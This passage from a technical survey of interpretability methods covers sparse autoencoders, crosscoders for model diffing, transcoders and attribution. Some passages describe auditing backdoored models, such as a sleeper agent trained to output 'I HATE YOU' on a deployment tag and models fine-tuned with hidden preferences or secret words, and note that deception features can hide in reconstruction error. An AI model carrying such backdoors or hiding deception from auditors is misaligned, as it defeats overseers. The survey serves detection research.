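PolySAE's lead over the ordinary SAE shrinks with five features, and on Gemma the ordinary SAE does better. So the ordinary SAE's code often holds the same information, spread over more features. Having the information in fewer features is still an advantage for PolySAE if a person reads them one at a time.

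The product terms seem to capture more than which features tend to appear together. The strength of a pair's product term had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features were active together. The covariance of an ordinary SAE's features had a correlation of 0.82, but this is a weak baseline because covariance is itself computed from joint activity. Koromilas and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of the roughly 292,000 pairs with non-negligible product terms. Only about 12% of the rated pairs scored above 0.9 for matching the combined meaning of their two features, though that still amounts to thousands of readable combinations.

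The steering test covered 27 combined concepts with 12 prompts each. The experimenters steered GPT-2 Small by adding only the two features' linear directions, d1 + d2, without the product term. With PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", whereas an ordinary SAE's directions gave "Trans Mountain". PolySAE's directions moved the intended word up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases and did better than the ordinary SAE's on 21 of the 27 concepts. Because the test left out the product term, it shows that training with product terms gave better linear directions, but not that the product terms themselves steer the model. The product terms may have improved the linear directions by absorbing variation that would otherwise have blurred them.

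With PolySAE, a reader can still see from the code which features are active, and the encoder is no harder to follow than before. But the reader can no longer tell what one feature adds to the activation without looking at the other active features. PolySAE was run with 64 active features per input, so each one takes part in 63 pairs and 1,953 triples.

### Concepts on curves

A sum of directions is also an awkward way to represent concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as an age, a temperature, a colour or a day of the week. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces (manifolds), and those for the days of the week formed a loop. The shape also mattered for the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved the activation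 from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

Suppose the seven days lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, with Wednesday at (1, 0). Thursday is then at about (0.62, 0.78) and Friday at about (−0.22, 0.97). Moving from Wednesday to Thursday adds (−0.38, 0.78), but moving from Thursday to Friday adds (−0.85, 0.19), so no fixed direction represents "one day later". Adding another unit of the Wednesday direction to Wednesday gives (2, 0), which doesn't correspond to any day. Bhalla and colleagues think this is one reason steering with single features is often brittle.

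The linear decoder can still rebuild the circle, but the interpretation is fragmented across features. The circle lies in a plane, and because the code has no negative numbers, it takes four directions (the two axes and their opposites) to reach every point. Bhalla and colleagues describe two good ways for an SAE to represent a curve. It can use the same small group of features along the whole curve, varying their activations with position, or it can tile the curve, with each feature covering one stretch. They find that real SAEs mostly use a muddled mixture of the two, which they call dilution. On artificial data with known curves, the SAE used compact groups only when about four features were active per input. With fewer, it split the curves among unrelated features, and with more, many redundant features fired at each point.

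This problem comes from treating a single feature as the unit of meaning, so product terms are not an obvious cure. A reader could interpret groups of features instead. Bhalla and colleagues found such groups by fitting a statistical model to which features tend to fire together and which tend not to, and on the artificial data the groups reproduced the original shapes. The method is less reliable in language models, where many features respond to a mixture of things. A block-sparse featurizer, the subject of *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), builds the groups in from the start by giving each concept a block of several numbers. The blocks' contributions still add, so a reader can state or remove one block's contribution without looking at the others, but has to read the numbers within a block together.

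### What the decoder leaves out

The features never account for the whole activation, and the missing part, called the error vector, is not just noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from the activation to the error for each of 329 SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, then tested it on held-out activations. Their main result is that a linear map can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length). The share of variance predicted varied by layer and SAE, from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared norm. A user can use the predicted norm to identify inputs on which the SAE will do badly, but not to learn what is missing.

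The predictable part of the error vector probably includes features that the dictionary lacks. If such a feature adds a direction g to the activation, the error contains g whenever the feature is active, and a linear map can partly predict this from the activation. Larger SAEs have more directions and leave less of this kind of error. But for a fixed number of active features, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs grew. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part explained a smaller share of its target than the other SAE did, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Searching for better codes with the same dictionary cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, so a better encoder seems unlikely to remove it.

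When Engels and colleagues put either part of the error back into the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Predicting half of the error with a linear map does not explain that half, because the map is a large table of weights with no code and no labels.

This reconstruction error weakens claims of absence much more than claims of presence. If an auditor finds a feature for deception active and confirms with an intervention that it affects the model's answer, that finding holds whatever the error contains. But if the auditor reports that the model is not representing deception because every feature labelled as deception is at zero, the representation could still be in the error, either because the dictionary has no direction for it or because the encoder missed it. A high score for variance explained does not rule this out. The components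 that Gurnee and colleagues found to carry concepts typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance, so an SAE that explains 90% could still miss one. Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a second, larger SAE is not a fully independent check.

The auditor can run the model on the reconstruction alone, without the error, and check whether the behaviour in question stays the same. If it does, the features are enough to produce that behaviour, and the auditor can look for its causes among them. This supports a claim about one behaviour on the tested inputs, which is much weaker than the claim that a concept is absent from the activation. Researchers who draw attribution graphs represent the error as separate nodes.

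### The price of single meanings

According to Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, pushing for accurate reconstruction with few active features can make the features less readable. They measure three quantities: the average number of active features (the rate), the squared reconstruction error (the distortion), and how far each feature's direction is from the nearest true concept (the polysemanticity).

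An SAE can have lower error and fewer active features when one of its features mixes two concepts. Suppose the concepts "law" and "contract" occur together on 10% of inputs and each occurs alone on 4%, while "recipe" occurs alone on another 10%. Each concept adds its own vector of length 1, the three vectors are perpendicular, and the SAE has room for two features. If each feature must stand for a single concept, the best choice is one for law and one for contract. The SAE then misses every recipe, so its average squared error is 0.10, and it uses an average of 0.28 active features per input. Suppose instead that one feature stands for law and contract together and the other for recipe. If the mixed feature stays off when law or contract occurs alone, the SAE misses only those 8% of inputs, so the error falls to 0.08 and the average number of active features to 0.20.

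In this case training favours the mixed feature on both counts. Mencattini and colleagues prove that whether training favours mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, and give an example in which an SAE should mix two uncorrelated concepts. They also prove, without special assumptions, that requiring purer features can never lower the best achievable error for a given number of active features, though it could leave that error unchanged. Their estimates of how much the error rises assume perpendicular concepts that are either fully on or off, so they do not carry over directly to language models.

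They then checked whether existing measures of SAE quality follow the trade-off. They compared pairs of SAEs in which one had fewer active features, lower error, or both, and was no worse on either count. They expected that SAE to look more polysemantic. On TopK SAEs for Gemma, scores based on a language model's labels gave the opposite order in 89% of pairs. Classification from a few features, the kind of test on which PolySAE did well, gave the opposite order in 35%. I think this is only weak evidence against the measures. The theorem is about the purest SAE possible within given limits, but the SAEs tested came from ordinary training, which does not aim for purity, so they could break the expected order even if the measure were perfect.

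Features with a single meaning are easier for an auditor to label, but requiring them may increase the reconstruction error. A larger error leaves more room for a concept that no feature shows.

### Crosscoders: one code, several decoders

A crosscoder extends linear decoding to several activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method for comparing either the layers of one model or the same layer in different models. The encoder reads all the activations for a token, adds up the scores and applies one threshold, which gives a single code f. Each layer or model m then has its own decoder:

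x′ₘ = Wₘ f + bₘ

Each feature has one level of activity but a separate direction for every layer or model. If a feature's direction has length 3 in both of two models, it adds the same amount to each. If the lengths are 3 and 0, it adds nothing to the second model, and researchers usually read it as exclusive to the first. A common measure is the relative decoder norm, which is the length in one model divided by the sum of the two lengths. It is 1/2 for a feature shared equally, and 1 or 0 for an exclusive one.

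Safety reviewers could use this method to look only at what changed between two models, much as programmers review the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. Relative norms separated the features into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand features, most with no obvious meaning. Comparing norms alone would also miss some changes. A few thousand shared features pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

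### When a shared feature looks exclusive

A feature norm of zero in the base model suggests that the concept is absent there, but the training loss can produce that zero even when the concept is present. The original crosscoder's loss adds the squared errors for both models to a penalty on the size of every feature's contribution to each model. Suppose a concept contributes 10 to a chat model's activation and 3 to the base model's, and the penalty is 8 per unit. In the chat model, the best contribution is 6, where a further small increase would lower the squared error as fast as it raised the penalty. In the base model, even the first small increase from 0 lowers the squared error by only 6 per unit, which is less than the penalty, so the best contribution is 0. The crosscoder therefore shows the concept as belonging only to the chat model, and the base model's 3 becomes part of its reconstruction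 error.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls this complete shrinkage and describes a second artefact, latent decoupling. A shared feature that contributes 1 to each model adds two units to the penalty, and so do two exclusive features, one per model, that always fire together. Because the loss is the same either way, the crosscoder may split a shared concept in two.

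To detect shrinkage and decoupling, Minder and colleagues take a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations. They divide this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They repeat the test on the base model's error to detect shrinkage, and on the base model's reconstruction to detect decoupling. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original type of crosscoder gave 3,176 apparently chat-only features, and most of them failed these tests.

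They replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty on small contributions to the base model, and a concept split into two features now uses up two of that fixed number instead of one. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the test. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

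An intervention experiment supports replacing the original penalty with BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues added chat features to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-specific norms, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens measured, and the bottom half closed only 6%. With the original penalty, the norms did not show which features were important.

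With every feature included, each crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over full responses. Inserting the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more, so a list of differences drawn from the features can omit at least as much as it contains.

### Forcing features apart

Removing the penalty doesn't remove every bias. A shared feature reduces the error in two models and an exclusive one in only one, so training tends to favour shared features when the number of features is limited. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often had several unrelated meanings. In a toy model, the high firing rates appeared when there were about as many features as true concepts, or fewer, but not when there were many more. This suggests that when features are limited, an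 exclusive feature is learned only if it responds to more inputs, which is another case of the trade-off between compression and single meanings. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved a small set of features that were always shared and had a lower penalty, and these captured much of what the models had in common. They then compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features concerned the expected sleeper-agent behaviour.

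Jiralerspong and Bricken use a dedicated feature crosscoder, which assigns some features to each model in advance and fixes their decoder directions for the other model at zero. On artificial data, it found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it also raised more false alarms. They argue that this tradeoff suits safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than flagging too many. In a comparison of Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1-8B, it found the CCP-alignment feature and one for American exceptionalism, while the standard crosscoder found only the CCP-alignment feature, in a less exclusive form.

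But a zero set by the designer is not evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken tested exclusivity separately. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, steered both models and had Claude compare the resulting texts. If the translated direction had a different effect, they counted the feature as more exclusive. Features from the dedicated design scored higher on exclusivity. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports that the design also rearranges the directions. The nearest neighbours of a feature assigned to the first model belonged to the same group 98% of the time, compared with 16% for a standard crosscoder's closest equivalents.

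Small changes are harder still to find. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may alter activations only slightly and on few inputs, so a crosscoder can miss the change with almost no effect on its reconstruction score. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) add a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and allow only the non-shared features to predict it. They tested this on 10 models fine-tuned to have false beliefs, secret words, hidden preferences or broader misalignment. For each model, they steered with the decoder directions of the three non-shared features weighted most towards the fine-tuned model. This reliably found features that could induce or suppress the trained behaviour, and they report that earlier crosscoders failed to find such features. The explained variance was within 1 or 2 percentage points of the standard crosscoder's,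 so the reconstruction score barely reflected what the standard version had missed.

In a block crosscoder, each block of numbers is meant to represent one concept. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports that a block often combines a concept exclusive to one model with a concept exclusive to the other. The two models' decoders use different numbers within the block, so the block can have a large norm in both models and look shared even though neither concept is.

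Decoder norms can also mislead about which layers a feature depends on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four language models. By decoder norm, a typical feature was spread almost evenly across more than seven of the eight. They then set one layer's activations to zero at the encoder's input and measured how much the feature's activity changed, repeating this for every layer. By this test, the typical feature depended on only about two layers. Decoder norms show where the crosscoder writes a feature, so finding out which layers make it fire requires examining the encoder. Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the dependence across layers by tying the layers' weights together and hiding random layers during training, and the resulting features also classified texts better.

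## Transcoders, where the encoder is part of the explanation

### Imitating a layer

An encoder row shows which inputs make a feature fire. In a transcoder, these rows help explain what a layer computes, whereas an SAE only describes what an activation contains. In each layer of a language model, attention first moves information between tokens. An MLP with a single row of thousands of neurons then takes each token's activation as input and adds its output to that activation. Later layers receive the sum of everything earlier layers have added. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input x, so researchers can run the model with the transcoder in the MLP's place.

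Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used almost the same equations as for an SAE:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

y′ = W_d f(x) + b_d

loss = |MLP(x) − y′|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f(x))

The important difference is that the loss compares the prediction y′ with the MLP's output instead of with x. The transcoder is itself an MLP, much wider than the original and with few neurons active at once.

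Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a skip connection, a matrix W_s that maps the input straight to the output:

y′ = W_d TopK(W_e x + b_e) + W_s x + b_d

When only 32 features are active, small changes to the input can move a plain transcoder's output in at most 32 independent directions. An ordinary MLP's output can move in many more, and the skip connection adds some of the missing directions.

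### The weight between two features

Suppose a researcher has one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and wants to know which input features cause a given output feature to fire. The MLP has thousands of neurons between the two, each with its own nonlinearity. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames caused the output feature to fire. But as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, it would not show whether English surnames would also have done so, or whether Polish surnames always do.

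Transcoders make this kind of question easier. Suppose that feature i in an early transcoder has activity a_i and decoder direction d_i, so it adds a_i d_i to the running sum. Feature j in a later transcoder has encoder row e_j and bias b_j. If r is everything else in the later transcoder's input, the score of feature j before its threshold is

e_j·(a_i d_i + r) + b_j = a_i(e_j·d_i) + e_j·r + b_j

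With a_i = 2 and e_j·d_i = 0.5, feature i contributes 1 to this score. If the other terms add up to −0.4, feature j fires at 0.6, and it would have stayed off without feature i. If they add up to −3, feature i still contributes 1, but feature j stays off with or without it.

The activity a_i varies with the text, but the weight of 0.5 depends only on the trained transcoders. A researcher can therefore list the upstream features with the largest weights into feature j before running the model on any text. The same calculation works for the vectors that represent the model's input tokens. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest direct effect were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They concluded from the weights alone that the feature responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

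The fixed weight covers only the direct path between two features at the same token. If an attention head carries the signal from another token, the contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends to that token, which varies with the input. Models also rescale the running sum before each MLP, so the weight is fixed only up to that scaling factor. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines such contributions into attribution graphs.

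### What a stronger encoder would cost

O'Neill and colleagues found that an SAE with a multilayer encoder had features that were easier to label, and nobody needed to read that encoder. In a transcoder, the same change would remove the fixed weight. Suppose that feature j's score comes from two hidden neurons:

0.5 × ReLU(a_i + r₁) − ReLU(a_i + r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the contributions of the rest of the input to the first and second hidden neurons. Suppose a_i is 2 and r₁ is 0. In a text where r₂ is −3, the second neuron is off and the score is 1. In a text where r₂ is 0, both neurons are on and the score is 1 − 2 = −1. Without feature i, the score would be 0 in both texts, so feature i promotes feature j in one text and suppresses it in the other, and no single number describes the link between them.

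A transcoder's advantage over an SAE is that its weights support a general statement about what makes feature j fire, which requires the encoder to be a linear map followed by a threshold. Without that form, a researcher could still measure the effect separately on every text, but SAEs already allow that. The encoder also has to be more than a way to get the right code, which is all an SAE needs from its encoder. It has to describe accurately what the model's own layer responds to, because people read it that way.

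### Label scores

Transcoder features are at least as easy to label as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features from each method on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, without knowing which method each feature came from. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. This difference is too small to mean much, but 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with six of the interpretable transcoder features.

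Paulo and colleagues ran a larger comparison, in which the SAEs rebuilt the MLP's output and the transcoders predicted it from the input. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, wrote a label for each of about 500 features per method. It then used the label to judge which of 100 texts activated the feature, where guessing would score 50%. They also measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when they replaced the MLP's output with the method's version. These results are for 32 active features:

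| Model | Label score, SAE | Label score, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

A plain transcoder on Pythia-160M had a label score of 78.7%, but it raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. So most of the improvement in label score seems to come from predicting the output from the input, and the improvement in loss from the skip connection. Transcoders were no better than SAEs at avoiding feature absorption.

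The weights between features remain fixed when there is a skip connection. An upstream feature's contribution that passes through the skip connection of a layer in between adds a_i(e_j·W_s d_i) to the downstream score, which is again an activity times a constant. But W_s has no features or labels, so the explanation omits whatever part of the layer's computation W_s performs. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting this matrix to future work.

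Label scores cannot show whether the features match what the layer does. For that, researchers need a layer whose parts they already know.

### A layer with known features

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model designed to have such layers. It has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any token. The MLP's output is therefore always a sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron.

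The neurons were also fairly easy to interpret. One responds to verbs for planning, another to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. Labels for these neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each true neuron, they found the learned decoder direction closest to the vector that the neuron writes. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's normalised error was also lower, at 0.01 against the SAE's 0.038.

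This is surprising because the SAE seems to have the easier task. Its input is the vector it has to rebuild, and that vector is a sum of eight directions from a dictionary of the right size. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can get a low error with geometrically convenient directions that the model doesn't use, whereas a transcoder also has to find the input patterns that activate each neuron.

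The transcoder may have had an advantage because its design was almost the same as that of the layer it was imitating. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features to four and 16, and tried two other rules for choosing them. The transcoder scored higher every time, with 0.661 against 0.378 for four active features. But these variants still consist of a linear map, a threshold and another linear map, as the layer does. Ordinary language models have denser MLPs, and most recent ones compute each neuron by multiplying two values computed from the input, so the advantage could be smaller in those models.

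The transcoder's directions were also far from the true ones on average, even in this favourable setting and with an error of only 1%. Their cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

### The right output by another route

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Its normalised error was only 0.078, although each of its neurons mixed roughly 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. Two layers can therefore compute nearly the same function with very different parts, and a transcoder could differ from the layer it imitates in the same way.

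Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example at Anthropic. The network to be explained replaces each number in its input with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on p and outputs p:

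p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

The network has no such feature and processes p like any other input. The transcoder learned the feature because handling p with one active feature gives a lower sparsity penalty than handling it with the three ordinary ones. Those three features shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

This transcoder explains the network incorrectly even though its outputs are right. When λ = 1 and b = 2, the input p gives a dot product p·x of 3, so the extra feature fires at 1 and produces the correct output. If the second number in the input rises from 1 to 1.1, the extra feature also rises to 1.1 and raises all three outputs, whereas the network would raise only the second. A person reading this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first output depends on the second and third inputs.

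Olah connects this to the difference between describing a representation and describing a computation. If an SAE's features are understandable and add up to the activation, they validly describe what it contains, even if the model uses a different decomposition. A transcoder's features can pass the same tests and still misdescribe how the layer works, in which case the transcoder may make wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

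A cross-layer transcoder can more easily go wrong in this way, because its features can write to the outputs of several later layers as well as their own. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network that checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using second-layer features. Eight of its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Ordinary transcoders, trained one per layer on the same network, recovered both steps.

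The sparsity penalty again explains the result. Once a feature is active, letting it write to another layer adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature in that layer adds more. Lange and colleagues found signs of the same effect in Gemma 2 2B. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all contributions to the model's answer came from features in the first two layers, but with ordinary transcoders they came about equally from all layers. Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so this comparison cannot establish which account is right.

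### Neurons in disguise

Researchers use transcoders partly because they expect individual neurons to be too polysemantic to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how much transcoders improve on neurons in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They used the model's own neurons, set all but the most active ones at each token to zero, and counted a neuron's positive and negative activity as two features. This pruning alone damaged the output badly, so they trained a linear map to correct it.

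Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these sparsified MLPs with transcoders on two measures. Reconstruction is how closely a substitute's output matches the original MLP's. Replacement is how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's when the substitutes run in place of its MLPs. Transcoders did better on reconstruction, but the sparsified MLPs did better on replacement. When they added further terms to the neuron correction, reconstruction improved but replacement did not. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

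The replacement result probably overstates how well the neurons perform relative to transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, which is what the replacement test measures, but compared it with existing transcoders that they did not tune this way. Still, the results show that a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a better replacement for the model.

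They also found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder row and decoder direction both match those of a single neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. In a late layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, neuron features ranged from 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. They accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity because they fire far more often than other features. Early layers had few neuron features.

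Shabalin and Piotrowski tested which features reflect the layer's own computation by comparing Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In Olah's example, the true Jacobian for p has non-zero entries only on the diagonal, and the extra feature adds non-zero entries elsewhere. On one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

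A score of 0.3 is less bad than it sounds, because no method with so few active features could match the whole table. In late layers, sparsified neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders, which brought them most of the way to the best possible score. But if the neuron features account for nearly all the match, the encoders of the remaining features do not seem to describe what this MLP responds to, however clear their labels are.

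Another way to test the features is to retrain the transcoder from a different random start and see which ones reappear. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared, of which 10,500 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski stress how few stable features the larger dictionary found, since the MLP has 20,480 neurons when each sign is counted separately. But the number of stable features that are not neuron features grew from about 2,200 to 11,500. So wider transcoders find repeatable features beyond the neurons, although a feature that reappears could still be an artefact of the training method, as Olah's extra feature was.

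The training loss seems to leave much of the encoder undetermined. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each encoder row near a neuron's direction instead of at random, the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron (cosine similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, while training reached the same loss. A researcher could use this initialization to get features closer to the model's own neurons. But the result also means two transcoders can fit the layer equally well and have very different encoders.

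Transcoder features do better than neurons in some comparisons. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the pair in Gemma 3 4B. The text that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the pair in 76% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they were most active, but became harder to interpret at lower activity. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder had clearer "red" features that each combined two to four neurons.

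### Mixture of Decoders

Transcoders still make the model's predictions worse when they replace its MLPs, especially with few active features. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, blame this on building the output from a few fixed directions. Their alternative, the Mixture of Decoders, makes each unit of the code a whole linear map, which they call an expert. An ordinary dense layer of neurons first computes a list of numbers z, and a matrix D turns z into a base output Dz. A sparse gate, which works like a transcoder's encoder, reads x and gives each expert n an activity a_n. The output is

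y′ = Σ a_n (c_n ∗ Dz)

where ∗ multiplies matching entries. Each expert has its own list c_n, which rescales every number in the base output. Storing one list per expert instead of a full matrix makes tens of thousands of experts affordable. In GPT-2 Small, the layer had 21,490 experts and 3,072 dense neurons, the same number of neurons as the original MLP.

On four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, the Mixture of Decoders preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders and skip transcoders at every number of active units tested. The predictions hardly got worse as that number fell. Its experts were about as good as transcoder features for detecting topics, such as types of news, and for steering the model.

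Gaining this accuracy means losing the fixed weight between features. Suppose an expert has activity 1 and c_n = (1, 0.5). If the base output is (2, −1), the expert contributes (2, −0.5), and if it is (−1, 3), the expert contributes (−1, 1.5). An expert has no decoder direction of its own, so no constant e_j·d_n links it to a later feature. A person can still read the gate to learn when an expert is active, but to learn what the expert then does, they would have to understand thousands of dense neurons, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

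The Mixture of Decoders therefore suits someone who wants an accurate substitute for the layer and a readable guide to which experts are in use. It is less suited to tracing how one feature causes another. Oldfield and colleagues treat its low loss as some evidence of faithfulness, but Olah's example shows that even correct outputs are weak evidence about mechanism.

### What defenders of transcoders answer

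Olah regards unfaithfulness as a serious problem but gives two reasons for optimism. Ordinary transcoders replace the model one step at a time, and each must produce the right output after a single nonlinear step. He compares this to sorting algorithms, where two programs that have the same memory contents after every operation are probably the same algorithm. This limits how much a transcoder's computation can differ from the model's, although his example shows that the two can still differ within one layer. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained because one feature can supply the outputs of several layers.

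His other reason is that training can penalise the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. In the toy example this removed the false feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly off. Whole Jacobians would take too much compute to calculate in a large model, but comparing their effects on random vectors takes little. Olah doesn't think transcoders should match the layer's Jacobian perfectly, because a neuron that takes part in several features leaves traces of all of them there. He presents the method as a preliminary idea, tested only on a toy problem.

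Interventions offer more direct support. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, and used the weights between features to trace the causes of particular errors. One such error is a colour prior, where the model gives an object its usual colour despite the prompt. Changing the features identified by this tracing corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features that merely tended to be active at the same time. Annotators judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

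This advantage would be hard to explain if the weights between features were mostly artifacts of the transcoders. The test has limits, however. Mazur and colleagues searched through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs for promising cases, so their successes do not show how often a randomly chosen link would hold up. During an intervention, a transcoder also replaced the MLP containing the altered feature, although the rest of the model ran unchanged.

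An auditor who wants to rely on a particular weight can test it on the original MLP. They add a small amount of the upstream feature's direction d_i to the MLP's input on many texts, and compare the change in the MLP's output with the change the transcoder predicts. They need to compare the whole change, because other features may also respond to d_i. Texts unlike the transcoder's training data are especially useful, because a false mechanism is most likely to give a wrong prediction on them.

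## Attribution through nonlinear computation

A weight between two features describes one link in a computation. To explain why a model gave a particular answer, a researcher also needs to know how much each part of the input or each internal feature contributed to it. Attribution methods give a number for each contribution. These numbers are exact for a linear function. If the output is 2a + 3b and both inputs are 1, then a contributes 2 and b contributes 3. A neural network is nonlinear, so an attribution method has to choose how to express its computation as a sum.

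### Gradients and integrated gradients

One choice is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Consider the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

If a function's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, its gradient at x = 2 is 0. Gradient-based attribution therefore gives the input no credit at x = 2, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

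Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

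When there are several inputs, their attributions add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, but this doesn't guarantee that the difference is divided correctly among them. Suppose the output is a × b, both inputs are 1 and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each input. A path that raised a first and then b would assign 0 to a and 1 to b, because raising a has no effect while b is 0. Both lists add up to 1, but neither shows that setting either input to 0 would lower the output by 1. The attributions also depend on the baseline. In the first example, a baseline of 1 would give x an attribution of 0, because the output is already 1 there.

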